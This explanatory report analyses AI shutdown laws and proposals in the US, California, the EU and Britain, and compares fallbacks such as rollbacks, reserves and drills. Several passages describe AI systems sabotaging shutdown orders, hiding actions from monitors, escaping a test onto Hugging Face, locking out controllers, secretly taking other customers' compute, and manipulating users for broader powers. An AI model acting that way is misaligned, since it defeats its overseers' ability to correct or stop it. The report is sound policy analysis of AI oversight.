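Six cases would be too few to separate these influences even if the measurements were good. They are also a biased sample, because they include only systems that somebody was willing to withdraw. If officials or executives considered stopping a system but decided that too many people relied on it, there would be no withdrawal to study and probably no public record of the discussion. One would therefore expect the sample to contain withdrawals that caused little disruption, whether or not highly disruptive ones are possible.

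In both American cases the government was already quarrelling with Anthropic, which probably made officials more willing to act. None of the six cases involved a system that most of the economy relied on, or strong evidence that a catastrophe was near. The Pentagon case came closest to the central problem, because officials declared Claude a security risk in February but were still relying on it in a war in March. However, they may not have thought the risk was urgent.

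## What shutdown laws require and whether the powers could be used

The Commerce Department used an export rule against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because no American law dealt directly with shutting down an AI model. Legislators have been trying to write one since 2024. Most of their proposals would require developers to keep an off switch, and some would let a government order its use. Few would do much to help people who lose a service they rely on.

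### California's first attempt

The California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It applied to models that took more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly and state in writing when it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy or adapted version that the developer controlled.

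The duty covered only copies the developer controlled. This made compliance possible, since nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. But it also meant that a developer could comply fully while a dangerous model ran on thousands of other machines.

The bill left the shutdown decision to the developer, who had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. That was sensible, because a careless shutdown could kill people. But the bill didn't require anyone to reduce that risk beforehand, so the clause would have given the developer a stronger reason to leave the model running as more infrastructure came to depend on it.

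Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost, so it might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, does not include a shutdown requirement. It requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

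*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Lawmakers risk locking in bad policies if they act early and leaving people exposed if they act late, so the law makes companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The disclosures help officials learn of a danger but give them no new power to stop it.

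### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the most detailed federal proposal on 23 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face breach. Under it, the Department of Homeland Security would write the rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and could order shutdowns.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. The act imposes duties on a company that runs such a system, offers it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

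A company that used a model only internally would have no duties for that model, however dangerous it was. The research model that did most of the hacking in July was used only internally. Lieu has also said that the bill as written would not affect models anyone can download (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called these models a difficult problem because users can change them however they like, but he did not rule out including them later.

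It is unclear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately or to all of a developer's large models together. If it applies separately, developers would have no duties for their newest models, which people know least about and can withdraw with the least disruption. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when the government stopped it, so it had earned nothing the year before. Applying the test to the models together would avoid this. Homeland Security could settle the question when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and every year after that.

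### What companies would have to be able to do

Each company would need the technical means to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend one account, one user or one pattern of use
- shut the system down

The bill does not define "shut down". California's 2024 definition included training and the developer's own copies, but under this bill a company could argue that it had complied once customers lost access, even if its staff were still running the model. In June, Anthropic's American staff kept using Fable and Mythos after the public lost access.

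When writing the rules, Homeland Security would have to consider requiring graduated responses to a credible risk, from slowing the model down or disabling one of its abilities to shutting it down. The responses include moving work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The department would also have to consider whether a response could disrupt critical infrastructure.

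The bill requires the department only to "consider" backup systems, so the department could decide that they were too expensive and require none. The bill also gives it no power over most of the organisations that would need them. A developer can keep last year's model ready, but it cannot make a hospital keep enough clerks to manage without any model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill has raised concerns about whether businesses could keep operating.

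### The incident that "has occurred"

The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown only after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would count, as long as it happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
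- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Supporters have described a broader power than the bill grants. Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Under the bill's text, a credible risk affects only the graduated responses that the department must consider requiring from companies, and does not allow the secretary to issue an order.

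An official could therefore be sure that a shutdown was worthwhile and still have no authority to order it. Suppose the secretary concluded from test results that the chance of a catastrophe was 5%, far above the 0.25% threshold calculated earlier for a $20 billion shutdown. The bill would still give her no power to act if the model had not yet misbehaved outside a test.

The bill might not have applied to either of that summer's crises, although the press release from Lieu's office presents it as an answer to both. In June nobody had shown that Fable had caused any harm or pursued a goal of its own. In July the models broke out during a test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach may therefore fall under the testing exemption. Lawyers could dispute this because the bill's definition of red-teaming, a form of testing that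 imitates an attack, requires a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the models reached Hugging Face. But the exemption also includes "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

The trigger is less strict about how bad an incident must be. Only the second item on the list requires any harm. Hiding an action from a monitor or pursuing an unintended goal is enough, and the latter could describe many ordinary malfunctions. The secretary could probably act before a disaster if a misaligned model made small mistakes first, but she would have to wait if it behaved perfectly until it was ready to act.

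The secretary's response must also be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Suppose a model hides a trivial shortcut from its monitor. A light penalty seems proportionate because the incident does no damage, yet the incident may be the best available evidence that the model deceives people. The developer's lawyers would argue that nobody should lose a service used by millions over a harmless shortcut. The secretary would want to respond to what the shortcut implied about the model's future behavior, but the wording does not clearly let her.

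She might also learn of the incident late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That deadline does not help if the company fails to recognise what it is seeing, as happened at OpenAI before the breach.

### Orders, appeals and fines

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress. This process would be more open than the June order, which the government never published.

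The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect. She would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test the company must pass before it restarts the model. An order could therefore lead to a negotiation like the one in June, with customers pressing for their service back and nobody sure what the company had to fix.

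If the company defied the order, the department could fine it up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the off switch, could cost up to $2 million a day. $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from the system takes in more each day than it could be fined:

| Annual revenue from the system | Daily revenue | Maximum daily fine as a share of daily revenue |
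|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $40 billion | $110 million | 18% |

The fine would be a serious threat to the smallest companies the bill covers, but the largest, whose systems probably have the most users, might treat it as a business expense. Looking only at revenue slightly overstates the incentive to defy an order, because a company that stops a model also saves the cost of running it. If running the model cost half the revenue, the break-even point would be annual revenue of $14.6 billion instead of $7.3 billion.

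A company that disobeyed would risk more than the fine. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, and executives who ignored the judge could be held in contempt. Customers and investors might also abandon a company that openly defied the government over safety. Anthropic obeyed the June order, but that order threatened criminal penalties, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not. Large companies would probably still obey the Act, mostly for reasons other than the fine.

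On 30 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses. He has a better chance of moving a new version through the House after that, because Democrats will control the chamber and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there. The new version would still need to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

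### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a shutdown switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. This avoids misuse by officials but relies entirely on those who would lose the most revenue from a shutdown.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. The Senate has not voted on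 the bill itself.

Senators of both parties told the Associated Press that week that no AI bill would move soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quoted Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If Warner is right, Congress will grant a shutdown power only after an incident, and under a law like Lieu's the secretary would then need another incident before using it.

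A draft bill by Senate negotiators would act at an earlier stage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to block models and a legal duty of care on AI companies. Officials can refuse a release much more easily than they can order a withdrawal, but they have to decide before the model is in wide use, and the power does not address faults that appear after release.

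The draft would also override state AI laws, and so would the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill to oversee the most advanced models. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. That list does not include shutdown orders, but a state that could not require incident reports would rarely know when to order a shutdown. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep stricter rules, but no bill text has followed. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants to add rules on how developers contain their models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Better containment would reduce the need for shutdowns, but any shutdown that was still needed would be just as costly.

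### The states

Governor Newsom, who vetoed California's first shutdown bill, published recommendations on 18 November 2026 that go further than the bill did. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop shutdown procedures verified by a third party (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Four outside experts advised on the recommendations.

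The order would be a last resort for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and show that they can shut their models down. A demonstration is better than a written promise because it can reveal a forgotten copy or a password that no longer works. It reveals less about how a shutdown would affect customers, unless they take part.

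Several of the largest developers are based in California, so a state order could stop a model for users worldwide. State officials would face complaints from hospitals in Ohio and banks in London, and the company would probably argue in court that a state may not regulate commerce outside its borders.

No bill exists yet. Legislators can propose one when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". The wording of the trigger will matter a great deal. A proposed California ballot initiative, summarised by the Legislative Analyst's Office, offers an alternative to Lieu's trigger. Under the initiative, a commission could issue emergency orders to address "imminent catastrophic harm", so officials could act before the first incident if they could show that one was close.

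The bill that became Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 originally required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted law dropped that duty and requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator can write after the system is in use. The law also allows the state to restrict people's use of computers only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which could make it harder for Montana to order a shutdown.

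### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act contains two separate stopping powers. Article 14 covers high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or running a water supply. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The safe state matters because a pump or a vehicle can do harm by stopping at the wrong moment, a problem that the American bills mostly leave to regulators. But the button stops only one use of a model, and the model keeps running for everyone else. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

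Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. No incident has to happen first. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion of revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, which equals 60 days of the largest American fine but only 11 days of the company's revenue.

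This is the broadest shutdown power in the proposals and laws compared here, and it is already in force. But the Commission has strong reasons to hesitate before using it, because it removes a model only from Europe. A withdrawal would put European firms at a disadvantage to American firms that still had the model, and it would do little about a danger that could reach Europe over the internet.

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from the argument that Britain would remain at the mercy of superintelligence built in America. The argument is right that a British shutdown would have limited reach. If Britain shut down its own data centres, foreign ones could keep serving the same model, and British customers would be worse off and only a little safer. The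 argument is weaker as a case against having the power at all, because a dangerous system might run in a British data centre, and an international agreement to stop would need each country to be able to carry out its part.

### How the laws compare

The table sets the main measures against the six conditions for a successful shutdown.

| Condition | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | California's 2026 recommendations (no bill yet) | EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) |
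|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lever works | Developer must be able to stop the copies it controls | Large commercial services must have an off switch | Developer must demonstrate a shutdown | No specific duty |
| Somebody has authority | Developer | Homeland security secretary, after an incident | State, if the company refuses to act | European Commission |
| That person learns in time | Reports within 72 hours | Reports within 15 days | Reports within 48 hours | Incident reports and the Commission's own evaluations |
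| That person accepts the cost | Developer considers infrastructure | Regulators consider infrastructure and backups | No fallback duty in the governor's summary | No fallback duty |
| People carry out the order | State can sue | Fines up to $20 million a day, and court orders | Left to legislation | Fines up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
| The system stays off | No rule | No end date and no test for restarting | Left to legislation | No fixed test for returning to the market |

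The measures are weakest in the row about cost. Each would add to formal leverage, but none requires the users of an AI system to be able to manage without it. The two that mention disruption only call for weighing it, either when deciding on a shutdown or when writing the rules. A secretary who weighed the disruption honestly might well leave the system running.

A clear legal power may still make officials somewhat more willing to act. A secretary who followed a procedure set by Congress, after consulting two other senior officials, could share the blame for the disruption. Critics would also find it harder to accuse her of inventing a power, as they accused the Commerce Department of doing in June. This could matter a good deal if the shutdown were moderately disruptive, but it would matter much less if hospitals could not cope without the model.

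### Vague triggers and political abuse

Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who decides. They have a good case on the other two points, because the Act doesn't define a shutdown or specify how far a system must stray from its intended goal to justify one.

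Paul's worry about prescription software applies less to Lieu's bill, because few medical products would meet its $500 million revenue test. Small companies would be exempt from the paperwork, but their software would still stop working if it ran on a large developer's model and the secretary shut that model down.

The vagueness also makes abuse easier. The government's behaviour in 2026 gives reason to worry, since a judge found in August that one of its measures against Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials who disliked a company could search its incident reports for a model that had hidden something from a monitor, and they could probably find an example at most large developers. The company's first appeal would go to the secretary who had signed the order. If the company filed its petition at the deadline and she took the full five days to reply,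 a week would have passed, and a company earning $40 billion a year from the system would have lost about $770 million in revenue. The bill provides no compensation, even if the company wins its appeal.

Supporters reply that the government already has this power in a worse form. After the June order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States can treat advanced AI as a national security asset but has no coherent rules on when to do so, Small Wars Journal reported. Lieu's office similarly says that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly". His bill would at least require a finding that an incident had occurred, a report to Congress and a route to court.

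This reply is good but incomplete. The bill does not repeal or limit the export rules, so an official who could not meet its conditions could go back to using those rules. The bill restrains abuse only if courts or Congress come to treat it as the proper way to stop a model. The appeals may also provide less protection than they appear to, because the court that would hear them refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic.

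Fear of abuse could also discourage reporting, because companies would send their incident reports to the department that could shut them down. The bill counts voluntary disclosure in a company's favour when the department sets a fine, but offers no similar protection against a shutdown order, which would usually cost a large company more than a fine.

### New security weaknesses

An off switch that stops a model everywhere would also be a target for hostile states and blackmailers, and it would become more valuable to them as more services came to depend on the model. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the most extreme version of this objection. The article also describes a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its human controllers, so the switch would not work when people needed it.

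The danger of a shutdown switch depends on how it is built. Developers can already withdraw the models on their own servers, as Anthropic did in June without any law requiring a special mechanism. Requiring them to keep and test this ability adds little risk, and the tests might expose weak passwords before an attacker finds them. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would send an order to the company rather than shut down the models themselves. The company's staff would carry out the order and could notice if it was forged.

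A remote switch inside copies that customers run on their own machines would be much riskier, because anyone who stole the code could disable the model at thousands of organisations at once. None of the measures compared here clearly requires such a switch. Legislators may be tempted to ask for one if they extend the rules to downloadable models, but users who can change a model could remove it.

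Supporters also dispute that the bill would hold the industry back. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and Lieu compares his bill to crash testing. Both comparisons assume that stopping causes little disruption. Braking a car doesn't cut off other people's electricity, as shutting down an AI system could, and carmakers crash-test a new model before people depend on it.

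Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Officials can't infer from that support how voters would react to an actual shutdown that stopped their pharmacy from filling prescriptions.

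## Ways to keep shutdown affordable

Shutdown laws mostly give people the authority to stop an AI system but don't lower the cost of doing so. Developers, customers and governments can lower that cost, but they have to spend money or give something up while the AI is still working well.

### Restricting a model before withdrawing it

A partial shutdown is often enough. According to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous after release can block particular users, limit how many requests the model answers per hour, filter out dangerous answers, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. The developer can also combine these measures, for example by cutting off everyone except approved customers who would suffer most from losing access, such as ambulance services.

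Keeping a list of essential customers who retain access when others are cut off costs very little. It works well if the danger comes from criminals misusing the model, but less well if the model itself is the danger. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a user asks a model to develop an antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model secretly replaces other customers' requests with parts of its own task. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except the essential customers, who keep getting useless answers to about 15% of their requests until staff shut the model down completely.

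Developers used several of these measures in 2026, including the approved list for Mythos 5, the new filter on Fable 5 and the ban on live internet access in Anthropic's internal tests. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted developers to agree on fallbacks with customers and write them into contracts, but there is much less public evidence that developers have done this. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the advice and added that developers need continuous monitoring and thresholds set beforehand.

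Governments have mostly adopted incident reporting. According to McEachran, the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in the United States in September 2026, would have the federal standards agency write standards for controlling AI agents.

### Going back to an older model

A developer that keeps its previous model ready can move customers to it when the current model is shut down. The older model usually accepts the same requests, which lowers customers' switching costs. Storing it costs almost nothing, and it can often run on the machines the withdrawn model was using, so customers avoid the shortage of computers they might face if they all moved to a rival. The main expense is testing, because customers have to check regularly that their software still works with the older model. The developer also has to keep fixing the older model's security flaws.

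Rolling back to an older model fails if that model has the same flaw, which is quite likely when a developer trains both in similar ways. Suppose withdrawing a model outright would cost $300 billion and rolling back would cost $30 billion. As in earlier examples, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and outright withdrawal has an 80% chance of preventing it. If the older model has a 50% chance of sharing the flaw, rolling back has only a 40% chance of preventing the catastrophe.

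The shutdown threshold is then 0.75% for the rollback and 3.75% for the withdrawal, so an official can justify a rollback on much weaker evidence. But the rollback prevents only half as much expected harm. If the probability of catastrophe is above 6.75%, the extra protection from a withdrawal is worth its extra cost of $270 billion, so she should withdraw both models.

Testing the older model for the flaw would make this choice easier. In the antiviral case, the developer won't bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same thing. This is sensible, but customers have neither model in the meantime.

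### Using several suppliers

A firm can also divide its work between models from different developers, so that if it loses one, it can move that model's work to another. Some companies already do something similar with cloud services. Form3, which processes payments for banks, runs on several clouds at once, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Because each cloud already does part of the work, Form3 does not have to start up an unfamiliar system during an emergency. This costs more in normal times, because programmers have to connect and test everything more than once.

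Using several suppliers protects a firm much less if they can fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. For example, two suppliers' models might run in the same data centre, or one might be an adapted copy of the other.

Suppose a firm uses two AI suppliers, each with a 4% chance of being shut down in any year. If the shutdowns are unrelated, the firm has a 0.16% chance of losing both in the same year. Now suppose that a quarter of each supplier's risk comes from a flaw that all advanced models share. The chance of losing both rises to about 1.1%, roughly seven times as high. With a third supplier, the chance of losing all three is still about 1.0%, because the shared flaw would stop that one too. A firm in this position would do better to spend the money for a third supplier on a fallback that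 does not use AI.

### Keeping people and older software in reserve

Trained staff can keep part of a service going whatever is wrong with the models. In the claims office described earlier, 20 people could process 10% of the claims if the AI stopped. Employing 20 more at $60,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year and raise that share to 20%. The extra staff would have to process real claims by hand to stay in practice, and this work would recover some of the cost.

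Older software can also help. A simple program that approves any claim below $200 would make more mistakes than the AI, but it might clear thousands of small claims while the staff dealt with urgent ones. The firm would have to keep the program up to date and limit how much it could pay out.

A reserve like this is easy to cut because it looks wasteful every year that nothing goes wrong, and a manager who gets rid of it can show an immediate saving. It also shrinks relative to the workload as the volume of work grows, so the firm should set a target for the share of current work the reserve can handle, as well as for the number of staff.

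### Limiting AI in essential services

If a hospital never lets an AI system control its ventilators, shutting down the system won't interrupt them. O'Brien and colleagues note that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, limiting the role of AI may be safer than relying on a fallback.

Stix and colleagues propose checks for less extreme cases. An organisation would consider whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It would give the AI only the tools it needs, with the minimum permissions for using them. For example, an AI that schedules repairs at a waterworks might be able to read the sensors but not open the valves. The staff would still run the waterworks themselves, so if they shut the AI down, they would mainly lose a convenient schedule.

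These limits can have the greatest downside of any measure in normal times, because people lose the good the AI would have done. A hospital that keeps AI out of diagnosis to stay independent of it may miss cancers every week that AI would have caught. Commercial pressure also tends to erode limits, and Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them broader powers. Even a hospital that keeps AI out of its own wards could depend on a laboratory that uses it for every blood test.

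### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Staff can act faster if they have agreed beforehand what evidence will lead to what response. This reduces the harm from delay, and it may protect whoever gives the order from blame. For example, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if someone demonstrably uses a model to design a new pathogen, the developer should call an emergency meeting, restrict the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous model. They also mention the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. In their antiviral case, the chief executive is asleep, and the night shift leader has the authority to shut the model down without waking her.

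False alarms are the main problem in normal times. Repeated false alarms disrupt customers and lead staff to ignore the next alarm. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

A trigger can also respond too late, because it depends on what it was set to measure. The automatic limit in the antiviral case trips when customers mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because software uses the rest. If the limit counts all answers, it will trip only when about 30% of them are wrong, roughly two hours after the trouble starts in the story. A model that deceived people more skilfully might never give an answer that customers complained about.

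### How chemical plants test their shutdown systems

Refineries and chemical plants have had automatic emergency shutdown systems for decades, and Feldgoise and colleagues treat them as the model for an AI kill switch. A typical system has sensors that detect dangerous pressure or heat, a controller that checks whether readings have passed a limit, and valves that close to stop the flow. Engineers usually keep it separate from the equipment that runs the plant, so that one fault is less likely to disable both.

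An emergency valve may sit open for years, and nobody will notice if it sticks. Operators therefore test the system at fixed intervals, often yearly or during the longer maintenance stops that come every few years. Suppose a valve has a 2% chance of sticking in any year. Just after a successful test, the chance that it is stuck is close to zero, and just before the next yearly test it is 2%. The average is 1%. In general, the average chance of failure is roughly

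yearly failure rate × years between tests ÷ 2

If it were tested every five years, this valve would fail in about 5% of emergencies. The international standard that many plants follow requires a common grade of shutdown system to fail in fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies on average. To meet that requirement, a plant with this valve would have to test it more than once a year or install a second valve.

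Stopping a whole plant to test a valve is expensive, so engineers sometimes close the valve only partway, which shows that it can move and lets production continue. AI developers could similarly stop the copies of a model that serve one region, or cut off a tenth of the requests. A partial test would reveal a broken off switch but not how customers would cope with a full shutdown, just as closing a valve partway does not show that it will seal.

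Refinery shutdowns are also easier to absorb than AI shutdowns because customers can draw on stored fuel for days or weeks. A hospital that relies on AI can hardly store answers to questions its patients haven't asked yet.

### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators have gone further than most in making firms prepare to lose a supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit plans for the technology services that support their most important work. The plans must be "sufficiently tested", according to the text quoted by Unified Compliance.

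Firms also have to keep a register of their technology contracts. European regulators used these registers to identify the suppliers the financial system depends on most, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. A similar register of AI models would give officials a much better idea of what a shutdown would stop.

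The registers and designations are in place, but there is little evidence that the exit plans would work. Tuominen (2026), a supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), writes in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks are behind on continuity planning and on renegotiating supplier contracts. Meanwhile, cloud services grew from about 4% of banks' technology budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025. In Deloitte's *DORA European Survey* (2026), 39% of financial institutions had no exit strategy for critical suppliers, and only 12% assessed what would happen if a supplier failed. Deloitte sells advice on such rules, so it has a reason to emphasise gaps, but its findings are consistent with Tuominen's.

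Under DORA's most demanding tests, the most important banks must let friendly hackers attack their live systems at least once every three years. The ECB has notified more than 80 banking groups. These tests can show whether an attacker could get in, but they aren't designed to show whether a bank could manage for a month without its cloud supplier.

Britain puts duties on the suppliers too. The Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies in July 2026 and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The rules cover how suppliers end a service, as the Bank of England's *PS16/24* explains, and require them to assess themselves every year, according to the law firm Linklaters. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although several sell access to AI models. Wraight notes that the oversight covers only particular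 services and that banks remain responsible for their own suppliers.

Banks may be unable to test their exit plans properly without their suppliers' help. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, reports that some suppliers will not share the technical details a bank needs to show that it could leave them in a crisis. A bank preparing to lose an AI model could have the same difficulty.

Denmark's central bank has recommended a different kind of fallback, which would protect only a few essential banking functions. Storgaard, an official there, describes a secure central store of customers' deposit data and emergency platforms that would let people use payment cards, receive their salaries and transfer money if their bank's systems failed. Hospitals could similarly choose the few tasks they must be able to do without AI. A limited fallback like this would cost far less than a full replacement,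 but everything it didn't cover would stop.

### The value of a yearly drill

A drill shows whether a fallback works before anyone needs it. At Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) seminar, an industry speaker urged financial firms to hold frequent, practical drills that include senior managers. Senior managers should take part because they will have to decide which customers to serve when capacity is too limited to serve them all.

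Suppose an insurer runs without AI for one day each year as a drill. The drill costs $1 million: $400,000 in overtime, $500,000 in lost business and $100,000 in planning. It reveals lost passwords and outdated instructions that staff would otherwise discover during a real shutdown. The table shows hypothetical losses from a 20-day shutdown.

| | Loss per day at first | How long this lasts | Loss per day afterwards | Total loss |
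|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drills | $3 million | 10 days | $1 million | $40 million |
| Yearly drills | $2 million | 2 days | $1 million | $22 million |

The drills save the insurer $18 million if there is a shutdown. If the chance of a shutdown is 4% a year, that averages $720,000 a year, which is less than the drills cost. But the drills also save money in ordinary outages. If the insurer has a 30% chance each year of a one-day outage, and the drills save it $1 million that day, that adds an average of $300,000 a year. The total of $1.02 million a year just covers the cost of the drills.

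Drills are more valuable to the public than to the insurer. If drills also spared the insurer's customers $18 million of harm in a shutdown, their average benefit would be $1.74 million a year. They would also make it easier for an official to order a shutdown. If 1,000 firms had the losses in the table, drills would cut the cost of a shutdown from $40 billion to $22 billion. For a $10 trillion catastrophe and a shutdown that is 80% effective, the probability of catastrophe at which a shutdown is worth its cost would fall from 0.5% to about 0.28%.

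This gives firms a reason to oppose compulsory drills. Suppose officials would order a shutdown in 2% of years if firms were unprepared, and in 4% if they had all practised. Each firm's average loss from shutdowns would rise from $800,000 a year to $880,000, and it would also have to pay for the drills. The public could still gain, because the extra shutdowns would be ones that officials had thought necessary but too harmful to order.

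Drills can mislead people. Staff who know the date can finish urgent work the day before, and people learn little from a one-day exercise about the exhaustion and backlog in the third week of a real shutdown. Drills can also cause the disruption they are meant to prevent, since computer systems often fail when people change them. According to Tuominen, changes to technology were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025. A hospital should therefore practise with one department at a time and be ready to turn the AI back on.

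### Compensating those who lose

Compensation spreads the loss from a shutdown without reducing the harm. People who expect fair payment have less reason to fight the order, which gives officials less reason to fear angering them.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers consider refunds or credits for customers, and perhaps cash for businesses that lose income. They also want contracts that promise a minimum level of service to include exceptions, so that a developer does not feel pressure to restart a dangerous model. Generous refunds make a developer more reluctant to stop its model, whereas exceptions reduce that reluctance but leave customers to bear the loss. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this danger and advise developers to decide how to handle the costs before release.

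A fund that developers pay into beforehand would avoid the conflict, because stopping a model would not increase what its developer owed. But the fund would grow slowly. A 1% levy on $100 billion of annual AI revenue would raise $1 billion a year, so it would take 20 years to cover a $20 billion shutdown. Governments could promise the rest, but customers might doubt the promise. Congress, for example, at first provided only 38% of the approved cost of replacing Huawei equipment.

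Compensation can also discourage preparation. If the fund repaid every loss in full, a firm would gain nothing by keeping a fallback. Germany based its 2023 payments for gas bills on past use, so people kept the savings from using less. A fund could likewise pay each firm according to how much AI it had used the year before. A firm with a good fallback would then receive as much as an unprepared firm with the same past use, but lose less in a shutdown. Compensation can't replace fallbacks in hospitals, because no payment could make up for deaths.

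### Losing ground to less careful rivals

Keeping reserves raises a firm's costs. Suppose a claims business with annual revenue of $500 million spends $1 million on a drill and $1.2 million on extra staff. That is 0.44% of its revenue, and a rival that spends on neither could charge slightly less. If ten years pass without a shutdown, the firm may have lost customers and gained little beyond easier recoveries from ordinary outages.

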